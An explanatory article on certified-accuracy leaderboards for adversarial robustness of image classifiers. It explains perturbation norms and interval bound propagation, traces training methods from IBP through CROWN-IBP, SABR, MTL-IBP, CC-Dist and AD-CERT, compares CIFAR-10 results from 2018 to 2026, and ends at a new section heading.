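# Certified accuracy leaderboards as a measure of progress in robustness guarantees

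## What certified accuracy measures and how the tables are kept

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that an image classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change to the image, up to a fixed size, can alter the label. Since 2018 researchers have competed on this number over a small set of shared image collections, and public leaderboards collect the best results. Unlike most machine learning scores, certified accuracy also covers cases that nobody has tried, which makes it harder to compute and compare.

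### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

An image classifier computes a number for each class it knows and chooses the class with the highest number. For many trained neural networks, an attacker can find a change too faint to see that gives a wrong class the highest number, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two independent groups. One, led by Battista Biggio, treated evasion of a classifier as a minimization problem. The other, led by Christian Szegedy, found the weakness in deep image classifiers and named it. Such changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, so testing a network on ordinary noisy images does not reveal them.

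The first defences were empirical, meaning that their designers attacked the defended network and reported how often the attack failed. A standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point near the image and computes the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. It then takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back within the permitted distance of the image, and repeats. An attack can fail because the network is robust or, as Li (2023) points out in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, because the attack is too weak. A defence can, for example, leave the network with a gradient of zero, so that PGD has no direction to follow even though adversarial examples still exist.

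Brau and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a defence withstands the known attacks, then fails against attacks that are stronger or merely better tuned. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) cites two studies, Athalye et al. (2018) and Tramèr et al. (2020), in which attacks adapted to particular defences defeated them. Work on certificates grew out of this experience. A certificate is a proof, for one image and one network, that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the predicted class. It holds against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows the network's structure and all its parameters, and against attacks that do not yet exist.

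### Measuring the size of a change

A proof has to state which changes it covers. Suppose an image consists of d numbers (three per pixel in a colour image, for red, green and blue), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an attacker adds a change δ to it. The literature measures δ with one of three norms:

- the l-infinity norm, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value;
- the l2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), is the Euclidean length of the whole change;
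- the l1 norm, Σ |δᵢ|, is the sum of all the absolute changes.

An attacker who alters two values, by 0.03 and 0.04, makes a change of size 0.04 in l-infinity, 0.05 in l2 and 0.07 in l1. The perturbation radius, ε (epsilon), is the largest change a guarantee covers. The perturbation ball is the set of all images within that radius of the original. If only two values can change, the ball is a square for l-infinity, a circle for l2 and a diamond for l1.

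A certificate in one norm implies a weaker certificate in another. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε can change each of an input's d values by up to ε, for a maximum l2 distance of ε√d. A network with a certified l2 radius of r therefore also has a certified l-infinity radius of r/√d. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, and an l2 certificate must reach about 0.43 to cover an l-infinity radius of 2/255. Several results in the l-infinity tables come from this conversion.

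### Four kinds of accuracy

For a given norm and radius, a network has four different accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that it labels correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within that radius. This is the quantity of interest, but usually nobody can compute it. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the strongest known attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that is both labelled correctly and proved robust.

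The proof amounts to a minimization. Write f_y for the network's number for the true class y, and f_j for that of another class j. The network is robust at image x if

min (f_y(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ)) > 0 for every j ≠ y,

where the minimum runs over all δ within the radius. A complete verifier solves this problem exactly, given enough time. For common networks the problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the cost can explode with the size of the network. As Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, explain, most methods therefore settle for a lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive, the image has its certificate. If it is negative, either an adversarial example exists or the bound was too loose, and the method cannot tell which. (Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the image, reaches its certificates by statistical sampling.)

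The table below works through ten imaginary test images at one fixed radius.

| Images | Label on the clean image | Best attack | Verifier | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | correct | fails | proves robustness | robust |
| 5 | correct | fails | undecided | robust |
| 6 | correct | fails | undecided | not robust |
| 7–8 | correct | succeeds | no proof possible | not robust |
| 9 | wrong | not needed | proves that the label is stable | stable but wrong |
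| 10 | wrong | not needed | undecided | wrong |

The network labels images 1 to 8 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 80%. The attack fails on six of these, so empirical robust accuracy is 60%. True robust accuracy is 50%, because image 6 has an adversarial example that the attack missed. Certified accuracy is 40%. Image 9 has a proof but doesn't count because the network labels it incorrectly. As Brau and colleagues note, a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong.

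In general, certified accuracy is at most true robust accuracy, which is at most empirical robust accuracy, because an image proved robust must be robust, and a robust image must survive every attack. (Certificates from sampling can break the first inequality, but only with a small probability that the researcher sets in advance.) The person running the test sees only the certified accuracy, 40%, and the empirical robust accuracy, 60%. Without any change to the network, a better verifier could prove image 5 robust and raise certified accuracy to 50%, and a stronger attack could succeed on image 6 and lower empirical robust accuracy to 50%.

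In real networks, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be narrow or wide. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network in several ways for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255. With a leading method of certified training, which makes a network both more robust and easier to verify, clean accuracy was 78.82%, certified accuracy 64.41% and accuracy under attack 67.69%. True robust accuracy on the test set therefore lies between the last two figures, which are about three percentage points apart. With plain adversarial training on PGD's adversarial examples, clean accuracy was 88.67% and accuracy under attack 72.41%, but certified accuracy was about zero because the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The second network may well be the more robust of the two. Its certified accuracy gives no evidence either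 way, because a low score can mean that a network is fragile or only that the verifier could not prove its robustness.

### Datasets and standard settings

CIFAR-10 is the main benchmark. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with 10,000 set aside for testing. ImageNet, in the version used here, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and the input to a network is usually 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 values per image. Many certification methods cannot handle inputs of that size, so researchers also use two reduced versions. TinyImageNet has 200 of the classes, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and ImageNet64 has all 1,000 classes at the same size. Older papers often also report results on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits on which certified accuracy is already very high.

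Results are comparable only at the same radius, and a few values have become customary. The l-infinity radii are fractions of 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 2/255 means two steps of brightness. The next table gives the settings that matter most here, with the highest figure for each in the main public table as of September 2025. A deterministic certificate is certain, given exact arithmetic, while a probabilistic one is based on random samples and has a small chance of being wrong.

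| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Highest certified accuracy listed | Type of certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 2/255 | 68.2% | probabilistic |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 41.78% | deterministic |
| TinyImageNet | l-infinity | 1/255 | 26.39% | deterministic |
| ImageNet64 | l-infinity | 1/255 | 13.30% | deterministic |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 36/255 | 78.1% | deterministic |
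| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 0.25 | 81% | probabilistic |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 1.0 | 40% | probabilistic |
| ImageNet | l2 | 1.0 | 67.0% | probabilistic |
| ImageNet | l2 | 2.0 | 42.2% | probabilistic |

### The main public table

These figures come from a table in Li and colleagues' survey, a "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) paper. The printed survey ranks the top five peer-reviewed results per setting up to August 1, 2022. The more extensive online version has 18 separate rankings and includes preprints, shown in grey.

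The leaderboard's maintainers copy the highest certified accuracy that each paper reports, without re-running the experiments. They accept probabilistic results only at 99.9% confidence or higher and rank them together with deterministic ones, marking the type in a column. Anyone can propose a new entry by editing a file in the site's public code repository. A comments column records some differences that the ranking does not show, for example that one method trained on additional unlabelled images, that another is not a neural network, or that a figure was read off a curve in a published graph. One MNIST entry carries a warning that its certificate considers only the second most likely class instead of all the incorrect ones.

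The top entry in a list can be misleading. An l2 radius of 36/255 is about 0.14, so a certificate at 0.25 also holds at 36/255. The 81% at 0.25 therefore implies at least 81% at 36/255, more than the 78.1% that heads that list. The maintainers note that they left such results out to avoid duplication, so the 36/255 list in effect ranks deterministic methods, apart from one old probabilistic entry. The 68.2% at l-infinity 2/255 is a probabilistic result from 2019, and the best deterministic figure in that list is 63.78%.

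### The benchmark by the same authors

Li and colleagues also ran their own benchmark, which is easy to confuse with the table. For CIFAR-10, they built seven networks with about 50 to about 200,000 neurons and trained each twice, once with adversarial training and once with a form of certified training. They ran 17 deterministic verifiers on the resulting 14 models under equal conditions, at l-infinity 8/255. Each verifier had 60 seconds per image, and a timeout counted as a failure. The test used only 100 images, so each image counts for one percentage point, and a score near 35% has a standard error of almost five points.

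In these results, certified accuracy depended heavily on the verifier. With adversarial training, the largest network had a clean accuracy of 66% and an accuracy under PGD of 41%, but none of the 17 verifiers certified any images. With certified training, the same network had a clean accuracy of only 46%, and its accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on certified accuracy, was 31%. Interval bound propagation, a fast method that computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, certified 28% of the images. Most of the other verifiers, including several that give tighter bounds in theory, certified none because they were too slow or their bounds were too loose. On the smallest network, complete verifiers certified 19% of the images even after adversarial training, close to the 22% accuracy under attack.

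The randomized smoothing tests used larger networks, 500 test images and 100,000 noisy copies per image. One comparison kept the network and its training fixed and varied only the mathematics used to turn vote counts into a radius. Certified accuracy at l2 0.25 was 34.2% with an early argument based on differential privacy and 68.8% with the tightest one available, so about half of the higher score came from the better proof. Readers of a table of copied results cannot separate the effect of the proof from that of the network, because each entry combines one paper's network with that paper's choice of verifier and computing budget.

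Mao and colleagues, however, call the benchmark outdated, noting that its best certified accuracy at l-infinity 2/255 on CIFAR-10 was 51%, although recent methods had passed 62%. Their library re-trains and re-tunes the main deterministic l-infinity methods under one protocol. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also re-runs methods instead of copying their scores, and it compares whole Pareto fronts, the sets of models where neither clean nor certified accuracy can be improved without lowering the other.

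### How current the tables are

The public table is also out of date. The September 2025 copy contains nothing newer than work published at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference held in May of that year. It still labels the top paper in its l2 36/255 list a preprint, although ICLR 2024 published it. It also omits the results of Mao and colleagues, which would lead the deterministic entries in at least two settings: 64.41% against the listed 63.78% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 27.73% against 26.39% on TinyImageNet. The differences are small, but a reader who takes the top entry as the state of the art in late 2026 will be wrong in some settings and can't tell from the table which ones.

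The certified accuracy tables have no good substitute. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, maintains a standardized ranking of empirical robustness. It excludes classifiers with zero gradients because standard attacks fail on them for lack of a gradient to follow, which does not show that the classifiers are robust. It does not rank certificates, and it refers readers interested in verified robustness to Li and colleagues.

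Papers with Code, a general site that linked papers to their software and ranked results across machine learning, was the other obvious place to look. According to Coursera, it had about 1,500 leaderboards when it shut down in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a site that offers itself as a replacement, reports in *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) that the owner, Meta, retired the site, that the old address now leads to a list of trending papers, and that only a frozen archive of the data remains. In May 2026 Niels, a member of the open-source team at the AI company Hugging Face, announced a revival at a new address, with leaderboards for fields from software agents to computer vision (*Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, 2026).

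The other surviving leaderboards are of little use for certified accuracy. HyperAI's *Provable Adversarial Defense On Cifar 10*, apparently a copy of the old Papers with Code ranking, has four rows, all from a single paper. Their scores range from 68.1 to 70.3 in a column headed "Accuracy", with no norm or radius given. The first entry in Wizwand's certified robustness list for CIFAR-10 is a standard accuracy of 94.5%, and a later entry is a "certified" accuracy of 90.4% at a radius of zero, which is just clean accuracy. The table by Li and colleagues has gaps, but it fixes the norm and radius before ranking results.

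## Bound-propagation training and its scores on CIFAR-10

Most of the deterministic l-infinity scores on CIFAR-10 come from certified training of ordinary networks. At each training step, these methods compute bounds for every neuron and adjust the weights so that the bounds come closer to ruling out a wrong label. Nearly all of the best-scoring methods still compute these bounds with interval bound propagation (IBP), which takes the least compute. After training, a slower verifier produces the final score.

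### Interval bound propagation by hand

A standard network alternates linear layers and ReLUs. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, y = Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b holds one constant per output. A ReLU, defined as ReLU(v) = max(0, v), then replaces every negative value with zero. IBP starts with the range of values each pixel can take, from x − ε to x + ε, and carries these ranges through each operation in turn.

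Suppose the inputs to a linear layer lie between lower bounds l and upper bounds u. Their midpoints are c = (l + u)/2 and their half-widths are r = (u − l)/2. The outputs then have

midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs, because a negative weight flips a range but does not narrow it. A ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

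A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let the image be the point (0, 0) and the radius 1, so that x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1. The network has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and two classes. The true class gets the score 2.5 − h₁ and the other class gets h₂. The margin, the true class's lead, is therefore m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, and the image earns a certificate if m stays above zero over the whole range of inputs.

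| Step | Quantity | IBP bounds | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | x₁ and x₂ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear layer | x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| ReLU | h₁ and h₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Linear layer | m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ | −1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The bounds are exact until the last step, where h₁ and h₂ both have midpoint 1 and half-width 1, which gives m a midpoint of 0.5 and a half-width of 2. m can reach its lower bound of −1.5 only if h₁ and h₂ are both 2, but h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Because of this loose bound, IBP cannot prove that the network is robust at this image, although it is.

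A simple example of the same error is y = x − x. Suppose one layer copies x into two neurons and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but if x lies between −1 and 1, IBP computes bounds of −2 to 2 for y because it treats the copies as if they could vary independently over that range. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and Mao and colleagues note that the looseness of IBP grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

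### Training on the bounds

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)), where mⱼ is the true class's margin over class j. The loss is close to zero when every margin is large and rises steeply when a margin turns negative. IBP training replaces each margin in this formula with its lower bound.

In the two-input network, the loss is 0.08 on the unperturbed image, where the margin is 2.5, and 0.47 at the worst point within the radius, where the margin is 0.5. The IBP bound of −1.5 on the margin gives a loss of 1.70. The IBP loss is never below the true worst-case loss, so a network with a small IBP loss on an image is robust there. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at an attacked image, which is never above the true worst-case loss.

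Gradient descent can lower the IBP loss by making the network more robust or by changing the weights so that the bounds become tighter. Smaller weights and fewer active neurons both tighten the bounds. After IBP training, interval arithmetic comes close to the exact bounds, although it would be useless on a normally trained network. IBP training also lowers accuracy on clean images. CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network that most of these papers use, reaches 91.27% on CIFAR-10 with standard training. With IBP training, according to Mao and colleagues, it reaches 67.49% at a radius of 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255.

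Training at the full radius from the start tends to fail because the initial bounds are very large, so practitioners start with a radius of zero and raise it gradually. Early IBP training, introduced in 2018, needed hundreds of passes through the data for this phase. In 2021 Shi and colleagues shortened it by choosing initial weights that keep the bounds from growing from layer to layer and adding a penalty that balances active and inactive neurons. Nearly all later methods use these techniques.

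### What CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP change

CROWN-IBP (2020) tightens the bounds. If the input v of a ReLU ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the output lies below the straight line u(v − l)/(u − l) and above either the line 0 or the line v. These lines are functions of the input, so they preserve the relations between neurons that intervals lose. In the two-input network they give

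h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.

Adding the two cancels x₂, so m is at least 0.5 − x₁, which is never below −0.5. This is still not a proof, but the bound is 1 higher than IBP's −1.5. The verifier CROWN computes such lines for every layer, which takes too much computation during training. CROWN-IBP instead uses plain intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the final output.

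The next three methods do not require the training loss to be an upper bound. They instead aim to estimate the true worst case more closely, though the estimate may be too low, and leave all proofs to the verifier that runs after training.

SABR (2023) runs a PGD attack to find a point with high loss within the perturbation ball, then applies IBP to a small box around that point. The box's radius is a fixed fraction of ε, and SABR shifts the box if needed to keep it inside the ball. A smaller box reduces the approximation error in IBP's bounds, but the training loss then doesn't cover most of the ball.

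TAPS (2023) divides the network instead of the input. IBP computes bounds through the first layers, and a PGD attack then searches within those bounds for the values that maximize the loss after the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small input box.

MTL-IBP (2024) is simpler still. It computes the attack loss and the IBP loss separately and takes a weighted average,

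L = (1 − α) L_PGD + α L_IBP,

where α lies between 0 and 1. A sister method, CC-IBP, averages the margins instead of the losses. With α = 0.5 and a perfect attack, the loss in the two-input example is 1.09, and with α = 0.004 it is 0.48, barely above the true worst case of 0.47.

Two methods from 2026 keep this mixture and add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design that has high clean accuracy but almost no certificates. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the teacher's activations just before the last layer and those of the new network, the student. For the student's activations, it uses the same mixture of attacked values and IBP bounds as the rest of the loss.

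AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, uses the teacher's class probabilities instead of its internal activations. Its loss is

L = (1 − α) KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α L_IBP,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it pushes the student towards ever larger margins. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target, which Melis and colleagues suggest makes the loss smoother. The student has to see attacked images for this to work. In a test without the IBP term at 2/255, a student that copied its teacher on clean images alone had an accuracy under attack of 30.72%, against the teacher's 72.41%, while one that learned from attacked images reached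 73.62%.

### Settling the open cases by branch and bound

Cheap bounds leave some robust images undecided, as they do with the two-input network. A complete verifier settles such cases by dividing them. The difficulty comes only from unstable neurons, whose ReLU input can be either negative or positive within the ball. A ReLU with a known sign is exactly linear: it outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron, treats its two states as separate problems and computes new bounds for each. In the example, it proceeds as follows:

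1. Split on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If the sum is negative, h₁ is 0 and m = 2.5 − h₂, which is at least 0.5. This branch is finished.
2. If the sum is positive, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The linear bound on h₂ gives m ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which can fall to −0.5. This branch stays open.
3. Split the open branch on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If the difference is negative, m = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂. If it is positive, m = 2.5 − 2x₁. Both are at least 0.5.

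Every branch now has a positive lower bound, so the image is certified. If the network were not robust on this image, splitting would eventually isolate a branch containing an adversarial example. Splitting can take a lot of computation because the number of branches can double with each unstable neuron. Thirty unstable neurons could produce about a billion branches.

Modern verifiers differ mainly in how they compute the bound for each branch. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses CROWN's straight lines, adjusts their slopes to suit the problem (alpha) and adds terms to the bound that account for the condition each split imposes (beta). MN-BaB also uses constraints on several neurons at once. In the example, it could use the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which proves robustness without any split. De Palma's procedure, which is typical, tries IBP and CROWN first, then runs an attack that may show the image is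 vulnerable, and starts branch and bound only if neither settles whether the image is robust. An image still undecided after 600 seconds counts as not certified.

Complete verification adds much more at radius 2/255 than at 8/255. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports that, for the original MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, quickly computed bounds alone certify 51.35% of the test images and complete verification certifies 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures are 34.64% and 35.44%. The SABR and MTL-IBP scores at 2/255 therefore depend substantially on verifiers that hardly existed in 2018. De Palma estimates that verifying a CC-Dist network on the whole test set also takes longer at 2/255, about 30 hours compared with about three at 8/255.

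Branch and bound also needs a suitable network. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons by sampling perturbed images and recording which neurons switched on or off. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. At a radius of 2/255, De Palma's verifier certified 64.4% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for the CC-Dist student and 1.2% for its adversarially trained teacher.

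### The record from 2018 to 2026

The table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of ReLU networks trained with bound propagation. Figures up to 2024 come from the main public table, and later ones from the papers themselves. The 2018 entry used linear bounds throughout training. Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev achieved the 60.5% in 2020, training against attacks on the hidden layers that stayed within bounds computed for those layers.

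| Year | Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Linear bounds | 53.89% | 21.78% |
| 2019 | IBP | 50.02% | 32.04% |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 33.38% |
| 2020 | Attacks on hidden layers | 60.5% | not listed |
| 2021 | IBP with a shorter schedule | 52.85% | 34.97% |
| 2023 | SABR | 62.84% | 35.13% |
| 2024 | CC-IBP (2/255), MTL-IBP (8/255) | 63.78% | 35.44% |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, retuned by Mao and colleagues | 64.41% | 35.41% |
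| 2026 | CC-Dist | 64.60% | 35.52% |
| 2026 | Wider tuning of MTL-IBP (2/255) and IBP (8/255) | 64.54% | 35.35% |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 65.08% | 35.84% |

At 8/255, switching from linear bounds to plain intervals raised certified accuracy by ten percentage points in a single year. Better training schedules added another three by 2021, and later work has added less than one. At 2/255, plain IBP scored below the 2018 result. The score rose when researchers combined bounds with attacks, by about six points in 2020 and more slowly afterwards.

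Some of the latest differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. The CC-Dist figures in the table are from the first of six runs. Over all six, De Palma reports average certified accuracy of 64.43% at 2/255 and 35.05% at 8/255, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.24 and ±0.50. CC-IBP without a teacher averaged 63.51% and 34.89% in the same experiments, so the teacher clearly raised certified accuracy at 2/255 but made no measurable difference at 8/255. It raised clean accuracy at both radii, from 79.83% to 81.59% at 2/255 and from 54.13% to 55.18% at 8/255.

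The ranking of the two teacher methods is also uncertain. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own set-up at 2/255, it certified only 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's result, while AD-CERT certified 65.20%. They used AD-CERT's settings and teacher for both methods, and they concede that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. The safest reading is that several methods now certify 64% to 65% at 2/255 and 35% to 36% at 8/255. (How much of such differences comes from tuning is a question that Mao and colleagues and the wider-tuning study both take up, and it needs a separate discussion.)

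### Weak proofs or weak networks

A certified score can stall because the verifier fails to certify images on which the network is robust, or because the network is robust on few images. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on certified accuracy and helps to separate the two causes, so the next table shows it beside certified accuracy. The figures for the first five methods come from Mao and colleagues, who trained them all in one library. The CC-Dist row gives De Palma's averages over six runs, and the AD-CERT row gives the main results of Melis and colleagues. The attacks differ somewhat between the three sources.

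| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 48.25% | 32.59% | 32.77% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 49.96% | 35.25% | 35.69% |
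| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 70.62% | 55.18% | 35.05% | 36.40% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |

At 8/255, a perfect verifier could add at most 0.6 points to the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP and at most 1.4 to that of any network in the table, so the main limit is the robustness of the networks. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 5.8 points higher than IBP's, but its accuracy under attack is only 0.5 points higher and its certified accuracy only 0.1 points higher. Nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy is on images that an attacker can still make the network misclassify. The architecture does not seem to fully explain the networks' limited robustness, since EDAC reaches 42.48% under attack with the same seven layers, though without certificates.

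At 2/255, a perfect verifier could still raise certified accuracy by up to 0.1 points for IBP, 3.3 for MTL-IBP and 6.2 for CC-Dist. As the training loss moved away from pure bounds, the networks became more accurate and more resistant to attack, but also harder to verify. A faster verifier might certify some of the undecided images without any new training, although nobody knows how many of them are really robust.

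Certified training methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six of them on the 10,000 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3. All six failed to certify 452 of the images, whereas practically no such shared failures would be expected if the methods failed independently. The pattern also held on other datasets, which suggests that some images are difficult for the whole family of methods and that a slightly different mixture of losses will not make them certifiable.

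### The paradox of certified training

Although loose bounds reduce accuracy so much, early attempts to train with tighter ones usually made the results worse. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bounds and certified it at a radius of 0.3. They measured the tightness of each kind on a single normally trained network, by plotting the share of images certified at each radius and computing the area under the curve.

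| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, used throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (parallel upper and lower lines) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox bounds are strictly tighter than the IBP bounds, so they certify every image that IBP certifies on the same network. The best possible network for hBox must therefore score at least as high as the best possible network for IBP. Training with hBox still ended three points lower than training with IBP, so gradient descent must have found worse weights even though weights at least as good as IBP's exist.

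Jovanović and colleagues identify two obstacles, discontinuity and high sensitivity. For a ReLU whose input v ranges from l to u, CROWN chooses 0 as the lower line if −l is at least as large as u, and v otherwise. With inputs between −1 and 1, the line is 0, and so is the lower bound. If a tiny change in the weights moves the upper end to 1.01, the line becomes v and the lower bound drops to −1. A gradient computed on one side of such a jump contains no information about the other side. CROWN-IBP and hBox also have jumps. DeepZ has none, but it is highly sensitive, meaning that its loss depends on the weights so non-linearly that gradient steps become unreliable. IBP has neither problem. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds and found that improving one property often damaged another.

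The CIFAR-10 results show the paradox at the large radius but not at the small one. CROWN-IBP scores about one point higher than IBP at 2/255 and almost three points lower at 8/255. With the wider tuning in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, CROWN-IBP reaches 60.94% at 2/255, five points above the best IBP network, and 34.41% at 8/255, one point below it. The tuning also varied the weight given to the linear bounds at the end of training. High weights worked best at 2/255, but good results at 8/255 required a weight near zero, which nearly reduces CROWN-IBP to IBP.

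### Functions that the bounds cannot capture

A second limit would remain even with a perfect optimizer. Many different ReLU networks can compute the same function, and the bounds may be exact for some of them and loose for others. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions have at least one network with exact bounds on every box of inputs. A convex relaxation is any method that replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a simpler convex region around it, as both intervals and straight lines do.

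IBP can give exact bounds for every piecewise linear function of one variable that only rises or only falls, but it fails on functions as simple as |x|. When |x| is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and x is between −1 and 1, IBP gives bounds of 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. An earlier proof by Mirman and colleagues shows that no other ReLU network for |x| gives exact IBP bounds on every interval. Bounds from straight lines can be exact for all convex piecewise linear functions of one variable, including |x|.

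Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for the two-variable function max(x, y) has exact bounds on every box, even with the tightest relaxation of single neurons. For example, the usual network computes y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2. Replacing the ReLU with the best straight line above it, (x − y + 1)/2, lowers the bound to 1.5. The result is surprising because max(x, y) never falls when x or y rises, so its values at two corners of the box give its exact range.

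This theorem does not by itself explain a score of 35%, because it rules out exact bounds but still allows good ones. Baader and others showed earlier that for any continuous function, there is a ReLU network that approximates it and has IBP bounds as close to exact as one likes, though the network may have to be very large. The theorem limits the bounds used in training but not the final verification, because branch and bound is complete. It therefore matters most when training relies heavily on the bounds and the network has a fixed, modest size, as is the case at 8/255.

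A later paper, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), extends the theory to relaxations that treat several neurons jointly. These can be made exact by adding a limited number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network or by dividing the input region into convex pieces. Single-neuron relaxations cannot be made exact by adding neurons, and they need more pieces when the input region is divided. The paper proposes training methods based on joint relaxations as a next step, but the results of Jovanović and colleagues are a reason for caution, because a tighter bound helps only if gradient descent can optimize it effectively.

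### Why progress stopped at 8/255

The newer methods rely more on IBP at 8/255 than at 2/255. In De Palma's experiments, the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 used α = 0.004, so the loss was almost entirely an attack loss, with a small IBP term to keep the network verifiable. At 8/255 they used α = 0.5. For SABR, the small box had 1% of the full radius at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255. At the larger radius, the newer methods therefore remain close to plain IBP and have most of its drawbacks.

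Mao and colleagues measured one of these drawbacks by dividing the width of the best possible bounds by the width of the IBP bounds, using a local linear approximation of the network. The ratio is near 1 when training has forced the weights into a form that suits interval arithmetic, and near 0 when the weights are largely unconstrained. At small radii, the networks with the lowest ratios had the highest certified accuracy. At large radii, all the ratios were much higher, and a lower ratio no longer reliably meant higher certified accuracy.

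Training also switches neurons off. A neuron whose upper bound before the ReLU is below zero outputs exactly zero for every permitted perturbation, so it adds nothing to the width of the bounds or to the classification of that image. Inactive neurons are not harmful in themselves. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switch off more neurons than IBP does and still score higher. At 0.3, where the task is harder, they keep more neurons active than IBP and again score higher. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified training methods keeps more neurons active at the larger radius, whereas adversarial training does. This is only a correlation, but it fits the low clean accuracy at 8/255, and neurons that die during training are hard to revive.

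A stronger teacher has not solved the problem either. The AD-CERT student loses almost 20 points of clean accuracy relative to its teacher at 8/255, compared with 9.5 points at 2/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255. SortNet, a network designed to limit how much any change in the input can change its output, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at that radius, so the images do not impose a ceiling of 36%.

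## Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

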